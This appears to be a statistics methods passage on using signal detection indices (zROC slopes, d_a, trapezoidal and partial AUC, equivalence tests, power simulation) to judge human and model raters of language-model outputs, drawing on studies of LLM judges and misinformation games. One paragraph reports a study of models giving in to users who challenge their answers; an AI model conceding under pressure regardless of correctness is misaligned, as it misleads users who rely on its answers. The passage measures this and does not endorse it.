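Yet the winning model did not describe the data well. The slope of the zROC and the fitted ratio of spreads should be equal, but for the base version of Llama 3 on trivia at a temperature of 1 they were 0.78 and 1.17. The slope implies a wider spread for correct answers, while the ratio, as Cacioli defines it, implies a wider spread for incorrect ones. Cacioli attributes such gaps to departures from normal distributions. The printed formula for d_a is also inconsistent with the stated definition of the ratio, so the exact values may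 be unreliable.

The choice of index can reverse the ranking of the models. At a temperature of 1 on trivia, Mistral had the highest d_a of the three models (1.97) and the lowest trapezoidal area (0.71). If the distributions are normal, a d_a of 1.97 implies an area of 0.92. When Cacioli used bins with equal numbers of answers instead of bins of equal width, Mistral's d_a changed by 0.45 on average, while the areas stayed stable for all three models. The area is the safer index for these data, and Cacioli's description of Mistral as a better discriminator than the instruction-tuned Llama model is doubtful.

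The gold labels were also poor. A human check of 1,200 judgments found that the scoring program had marked 30.1% of correct answers as wrong. Such errors can affect some conditions more than others, although Cacioli argues that they lower every estimate alike and leave comparisons between conditions intact. For the base model on trivia, the area rose from 0.75 at the lowest temperature to 0.86 at the highest, while measured accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. If the program missed 30.1% of correct answers at every temperature, about 62% of the answers marked wrong at the lowest temperature would really be correct, compared with 22% at the highest. The bad labels would then have lowered the area much more at low temperatures, which could explain part of the rise.

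Even without flaws, this study would offer only an analogy to human rating, not evidence about it. Researchers can read a model's log-probability directly, but they cannot directly observe the strength of a person's evidence. The model also wrote the answers it was "rating", so its mistakes were answers to which it had already assigned high probability. Cacioli found that correct answers from the answer key scored about the same as the model's own wrong answers in most conditions, but far above randomly chosen wrong answers, with a d_a of 1.7 to 3.4. A person checking an answer against a passage uses different evidence, and there is no reason to expect that evidence to have the same spreads.

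Slopes can differ between tasks even when all the observers are language models. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) reports how often models give in to users who challenge their answers, counting a concession to a user who is right as a hit. Across four kinds of pressure, GPT-6 Luna Pro's hit rate ranged from 0.40 to 0.83 and its false-alarm rate from 0.03 to 0.21, while d′ stayed between 1.58 and 1.72. The four points lie close to a zROC line with a slope of about 1, well above the 0.57 that Cacioli found for Mistral. They form a single curve only if pressure changes only the criterion. That assumption may not hold, because d′ was only 0.69 in a neutral condition, but the model conceded so rarely there that the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.12 to 1.30.

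## Comparing raters across training conditions

Suppose raters use the same six-point scale to judge a model's outputs before and after training on human feedback. Each condition produces a table of twelve counts, like those for Conditions A and B. A researcher can compare the two tables in five steps:

1. Plot both ROC curves and both zROCs. Look for curves that cross, zROCs that bend and ratings that nobody used.
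2. Fit the unequal-variance model to each condition separately. The two fits have 14 parameters for 20 free counts, which leaves six degrees of freedom to test the model.
3. Refit both conditions with a common slope, and use a likelihood-ratio test with one degree of freedom to see whether the fit becomes significantly worse.
4. Keep the common slope and refit with a common distance as well. Both conditions now share one ROC curve, so this is a test of equal sensitivity, again with one degree of freedom.
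5. Compare the criteria. Forcing all five to be equal removes five more parameters.

For Conditions A and B, steps 3 and 4 should show no difference beyond sampling error, and step 5 would show that every criterion fell by 0.8.

The order matters because curves with different slopes cross, so neither condition has higher sensitivity at every false-alarm rate. In that case, the researcher should report both curves, the difference in A_z, and the partial area over a range chosen in advance. Step 5 also needs a common curve, because the model measures criteria from the mean of the incorrect outputs, in units of their spread. If the model fits badly at step 2, perhaps because raters either find a decisive error or guess, it is better to skip the slope tests and compare areas.

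### Three patterns

The table below starts from Condition A and changes one thing at a time. Condition B is the leniency shift. The other two cases keep Condition A's criteria and its distribution for correct outputs. In the loss of sensitivity, all the incorrect outputs become more convincing, so their mean evidence strength rises by 0.4. In the change of spread, their mean stays the same as in Condition A, but their standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.6 because training has made some of them very convincing and others obviously wrong.

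| | Before | Leniency shift | Loss of sensitivity | Change of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, approving 4–6 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| H, approving 4–6 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| d′, strictest cutoff | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| d′, middle cutoff | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| d′, most lenient cutoff | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| zROC slope | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| d_a | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
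| A_z | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Trapezoidal AUC | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Average hit rate, F from 0 to 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Average hit rate, F from 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Only d_a, A_z and the partial areas, which here come from the fitted curves, correctly stay the same after the leniency shift. The trapezoidal AUC falls slightly and d′ falls more. Every index falls when sensitivity is lost, although d′ might not if the criteria moved at the same time.

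No single number correctly summarizes the change of spread. At the strictest cutoff, raters now approve 16% of errors instead of 5%, but at the most lenient cutoff they approve 69% instead of 79%. d_a and both full areas correctly show that raters rank fewer pairs in the right order, but they do not reflect the improvement at the lenient end. d′ can fall or rise, depending on the cutoff. Each partial area is correct for its own range. This change is twice as damaging as the loss of sensitivity for a developer who tolerates few false alarms, but it hardly matters for one who works at false-alarm rates between 0.40 and 0.70.

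The slope distinguishes this pattern from the other two, but only in a large study. With 1,000 independent judgments of each kind of output per condition, slopes of 0.80 and 1.28 differ by more than six standard errors. With 100, they differ by about two, so step 3 would often miss the difference. A researcher with a small sample should therefore also compare d_a without constraining the slopes to be equal, even if the slope test is not significant.

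### When the outputs change as well

The area under the curve depends on both the raters and the outputs they judge. If the same people judge outputs from both versions of the model in random order, without knowing which version wrote each one, their general skill can't differ between conditions. A lower area for the trained model then means that its correct and incorrect outputs are harder to tell apart. If different people judge each version, or everyone judges the trained model last, a lower area might also mean that the raters were less able or more tired. No index computed from the ratings can separate these explanations.

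Researchers sometimes try to hold difficulty constant by keeping only the questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did for their false-alarm rates. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on 1,000 questions from 50% to 55%. Both versions are right on 400 questions and wrong on 350, the original alone is right on 100, and the trained model alone is right on 150. Keeping only the 350 shared failures discards 150 of the original's 500 errors and 100 of the trained model's 450. The discarded errors probably come from easier questions, so the false-alarm rates describe how people judge wrong answers to hard questions.

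This selection also leaves no matching set of correct outputs, since both versions answered all 350 questions wrong. Taking the hits from the 400 questions that both versions got right would compare correct answers to easy questions with wrong answers to hard ones. A rater who approved every answer to an easy-looking question, without checking any, would then score well above chance.

A better match requires several answers to each question from each version. The researcher keeps only the questions that each version answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once, and computes the area only from pairs of answers to the same question. A question's difficulty then can't help raters tell the two answers apart. The result covers only questions that both versions sometimes get right, so the researcher should also report the area for all outputs.

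Ratings also can't show why the criteria seem to have moved. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) discusses this problem for people who rated news as less reliable after playing an educational game. The players may have started to demand more evidence, or both true and false news may have started to seem less reliable. Raising every criterion produces the same hit and false-alarm rates as lowering both distributions by the same amount.

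For model outputs, a more polished style could make correct and incorrect answers more convincing by the same amount, which would look like a shift toward leniency. Mixing both versions' outputs in random order also helps identify the cause of this shift. If raters can't tell which version produced an output, they can't apply a different criterion to each version, so the shift must come from the outputs. In separate sessions, raters may learn how often each version is right and adjust their criteria. Repeating a fixed set of reference outputs in both sessions would reveal such a change.

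Dong and colleagues had a similar problem when comparing language models' criteria across benchmarks, because a criterion estimated from yes/no labels depends on each benchmark's mix of examples. They wrote 1,880 questions about whether a tool would help in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and scored each from −3 to +3 by a rule. The score at which a model says "yes" half the time gives its criterion on a fixed scale. A researcher could similarly plant errors of graded severity in both versions' outputs. But the computed scale may not match the observer's own. In their study, the models' answers depended on whether the score was negative and hardly at all on its size, so the models accepted actions that left things no better about as often as helpful ones.

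### Standard errors and shared raters

The usual test for a difference between two areas comes from a 1988 paper by Elizabeth DeLong, David DeLong and Daniel Clarke-Pearson. Each correct output gets a score equal to the share of incorrect outputs rated below it, with ties counting half. Each incorrect output gets the share of correct outputs rated above it. Both sets of scores average to the trapezoidal AUC, and their variances give its standard error:

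SE² = (variance of correct outputs' scores / number of correct outputs) + (variance of incorrect outputs' scores / number of incorrect outputs)

For Condition A the two variances are 0.074 and 0.048, so the standard error is 0.011 with 1,000 outputs of each kind and 0.035 with 100.

When two conditions have unrelated outputs, the squared standard error of the difference between their areas is the sum of the two squared standard errors. In the larger study, this gives a standard error of 0.016 for the difference. When two groups of raters judge the same outputs, the errors in their areas tend to go in the same direction, so the researcher subtracts twice the covariance from that sum. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.011. A comparison before and after training can't use this paired formula even when the questions are the same, because the outputs differ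 and an answer may be correct in one condition and wrong in the other.

Both formulas assume independent ratings, so they understate the uncertainty when ratings share a rater or an output. Suppose ten people rate every output and the scores for the same output correlate at 0.2. Then 1,000 ratings carry about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 357 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.011 to 0.019. Correlation between ratings from the same rater would increase the standard error further.

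A bootstrap can account for both kinds of dependence. The researcher draws a new set of raters and a new set of questions, both with replacement, and keeps each question's outputs from the two versions together. They then repeat this a few thousand times, recompute the difference in area each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as a 95% interval. Resampling only the questions gives an interval that applies only to these particular raters. With ten raters, like the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study, researchers can't learn much about raters in general from any resampling method.

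Radiologists have the same problem when several readers examine many scans, and they have developed "multi-reader multi-case" methods for it. These treat both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. One of the standard methods, which Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette introduced in 1995, divides the uncertainty into parts. If J raters judge both conditions and the outputs in the two conditions are unrelated, the variance of the difference in average area is

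(2/J) · [T + E + (J − 1)·C]

Here T is the variance due to real differences in how training affects each rater's area, E is the sampling variance of one rater's area, and C is the covariance between two raters' areas that arises because they judged the same outputs. As J grows, the expression approaches 2C, so extra raters can't remove the uncertainty from having few outputs.

Suppose every rater judges 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs per condition, E is 0.035², C is 40% of E, and T is 0.02². The standard error is then 0.035 with ten raters, and increasing the number of raters to 100 only reduces it to 0.032. Doubling the number of outputs with ten raters reduces it to 0.025.

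These methods use one area per rater, so they also avoid the drop in area under a pooled curve when raters' criteria diverge after training. Having few outputs makes a trapezoidal area noisy but does not bias it. For d_a, a hierarchical model is the better choice when each person gives only a few dozen ratings. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to 22 reasoning studies.

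### Language models as judges before and after post-training

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, avoided the problem of changing outputs by keeping the texts fixed and changing the judges. Six open base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. Post-training is the tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could separate human and AI texts well in all three sets, so the texts contained usable evidence.

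Laubrock used the difference between the log-probabilities of the answers "AI" and "human" as the evidence strength, computed the area under the ROC curve, and converted it to d′:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Converting the area to d′ reverses the formula A_z = Φ(d_a/√2), so the result is d_a if the underlying distributions are normal. Unlike a d′ from yes/no answers, it doesn't depend on the model's threshold for answering yes. That was essential because, in 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Since z is infinite for a perfect area, Laubrock capped the area according to the number of texts, which limits d′ to 3.64 with 100 pairs.

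Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average d′ fell by 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), from about +0.09 to −0.25. These values correspond to areas under the ROC curve of 0.52 and 0.43, so the judges were close to chance before post-training and slightly worse than chance afterwards. A leniency shift can't explain an area below 0.5, which means that the post-trained models tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

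The 18 comparisons come from six model families and three sets of texts, so they are not independent. Laubrock therefore averaged the changes within each family and tested the six averages, which gave p = 0.012. An analysis of all 18 comparisons gave p = 0.003, which Laubrock considers too optimistic. For individual comparisons, the bootstrap resampled whole groups of texts derived from the same human original and evaluated both versions of the model on the same resampled texts.

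The size of the effect also depended on the prompt. When the question came before the text, the change in individual comparisons shifted by 0.30 on average, and the test across families was no longer significant (p = 0.16). Averaged over three prompts, the fall was 0.29 (interval 0.03 to 0.54). The evidence for an average decline is therefore fairly good, but a result for one model with one prompt is unreliable.

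Laubrock also checked whether changing bias affects sensitivity. Telling the models that 80% of the texts were written by AI, instead of 20%, reliably moved the criterion in 42 of 72 comparisons. But d′ also changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Human raters might react the same way, so a small difference in sensitivity between conditions with different base rates deserves caution.

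The post-trained models also gave more extreme answers. Among texts of the same kind, their log-probability differences had standard deviations of 0.61 to 2.89, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 for the base models. In a comparison of average scores, this stretching of the scale would have looked like better discrimination. It does not affect the area under the curve.

### Training people to recognize misinformation

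In the human comparison, the raters received the training. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are online games in which players spread false news to learn how others do it. In earlier studies, people rated the credibility of news items from 1 to 7 before and after playing, and researchers compared the average ratings. Ratings usually fell more for false items than for true ones, which seemed to show that players had become better at telling them apart.

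A stricter criterion can produce the same result on a curved ROC. Reversing the leniency shift from the first section lowers the false-alarm rate from 0.65 to 0.40 and the hit rate only from 0.93 to 0.80, while d′ stays at 1.09. A later paper by Higham and others also shows that the difference between average ratings of true and false items depends on where people place their criteria.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies using each person's trapezoidal area and a measure of bias that is positive for strict raters. In one study, the average area for 96 *Bad News* players did not change significantly (0.73 to 0.75), but the bias measure rose from 0.07 to 0.24. Neither measure changed significantly for 102 people who played *Tetris*. Becoming stricter can slightly raise a trapezoidal area, as a move from Condition B to Condition A would, so using this area probably did not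 hide a real gain in accuracy.

The largest study did find a gain, from 0.88 to 0.91 among 13,564 players. But it had only two true items, both about events with heavy media coverage, such as Brexit. Players already rated these items 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game. A general increase in suspicion could hardly affect those ratings but could still lower the ratings of the more ambiguous false items. The same could happen with raters of AI outputs if the correct answers were obvious and the errors were not.

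Across all five studies, the area under the curve rose by an average of 0.17 standard deviations for players and 0.09 for controls. The difference of 0.08 was not significant, but players became significantly stricter than controls. Some of the apparent gains came from a *Go Viral!* study whose follow-up test used easier headlines, which raised the areas of both players and controls.

Another study, of 1,002 people in India, found a larger gain of 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and a second set afterwards. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. The average area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The cause of the earlier gain is still unclear. The obvious explanation is that the second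 set was easier, but even the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order showed no significant improvement.

The wider dispute is also unresolved. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) fitted a hierarchical model to 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, considers this strong evidence but points out that all the experiments came from one extended research group and may share a flaw, such as unrealistically obvious false items. A larger sample would not correct such a flaw. The reanalysis shows that average ratings were inadequate evidence of better discrimination, but it does not prove that the games have no effect on it.

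### Supporting a claim of no change

A non-significant difference is often estimated too imprecisely to show that nothing changed. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's comparison of players with controls, the difference of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations and includes worthwhile gains. They also report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without a change. For the 96 *Bad News* players, the data on area under the ROC curve were about six times as probable under no change, but this ratio depends on the size of change assumed in the alternative model.

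A researcher can test the claim more directly with an equivalence test. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that distance of zero, the researcher can reject any larger difference at the 5% level.

The margin should reflect practical consequences. At Condition A's slope, a fall in A_z from 0.73 to 0.70 means that raters who approve 31% of errors would approve 61% of correct outputs instead of 66%. If that loss is just tolerable, the margin is 0.03. With 1,000 independent judgments of errors and 1,000 of correct outputs per condition, the 90% interval extends 0.026 to either side of the estimated difference, so only an estimate very close to zero would pass. An 80% chance of passing when A_z has not changed requires about 2,300 of each.

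Leniency lowers the trapezoidal area by 0.018 between Conditions A and B, which is more than half of a 0.03 margin. A fitted A_z is therefore the better basis for the test if the model fits.

### Choosing the sample size by simulation

By a rough calculation, a study needs about 280 independent judgments of each kind per condition to have 80% power to detect the loss of sensitivity in the table above, a fall of 0.087 in trapezoidal area. Detecting a fall of 0.03 with the same power takes about 2,200. If ratings of the same output are correlated as in the earlier example, these numbers rise to about 790 and 6,100.

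A simulation can include details that the formula leaves out. The researcher uses a pilot study to choose plausible distributions and criteria. Each simulated rater gets their own sensitivity and criteria, and each question gets its own difficulty, which affects the outputs of both versions. The program then generates ratings for the planned number of raters and outputs and runs the full planned analysis, including any bootstrap and any rule for excluding people who use too few ratings. After 1,000 repetitions, the share of significant results estimates the study's power.

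The researcher should run the same program with a leniency shift and no change in sensitivity. About 5% of these simulated studies should find a difference in sensitivity. With 1,000 repetitions, sampling error alone could easily produce 4% or 6%, but a rate of 15% would show that the index or its standard error is unsuitable. A third run that changes only the spread would show how often the slope test detects curves that cross.

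Designs with the same total number of ratings are also worth comparing. Forty raters who each judge the same 50 outputs produce 2,000 ratings, as do ten raters who each judge the same 200. The second design covers more outputs and gives more stable individual curves, while the first gives more information about how raters differ. Giving each of the 40 raters a different, overlapping set of outputs can combine many raters with many outputs, but the analysis then needs a hierarchical model or a bootstrap that can handle missing combinations of rater and output.
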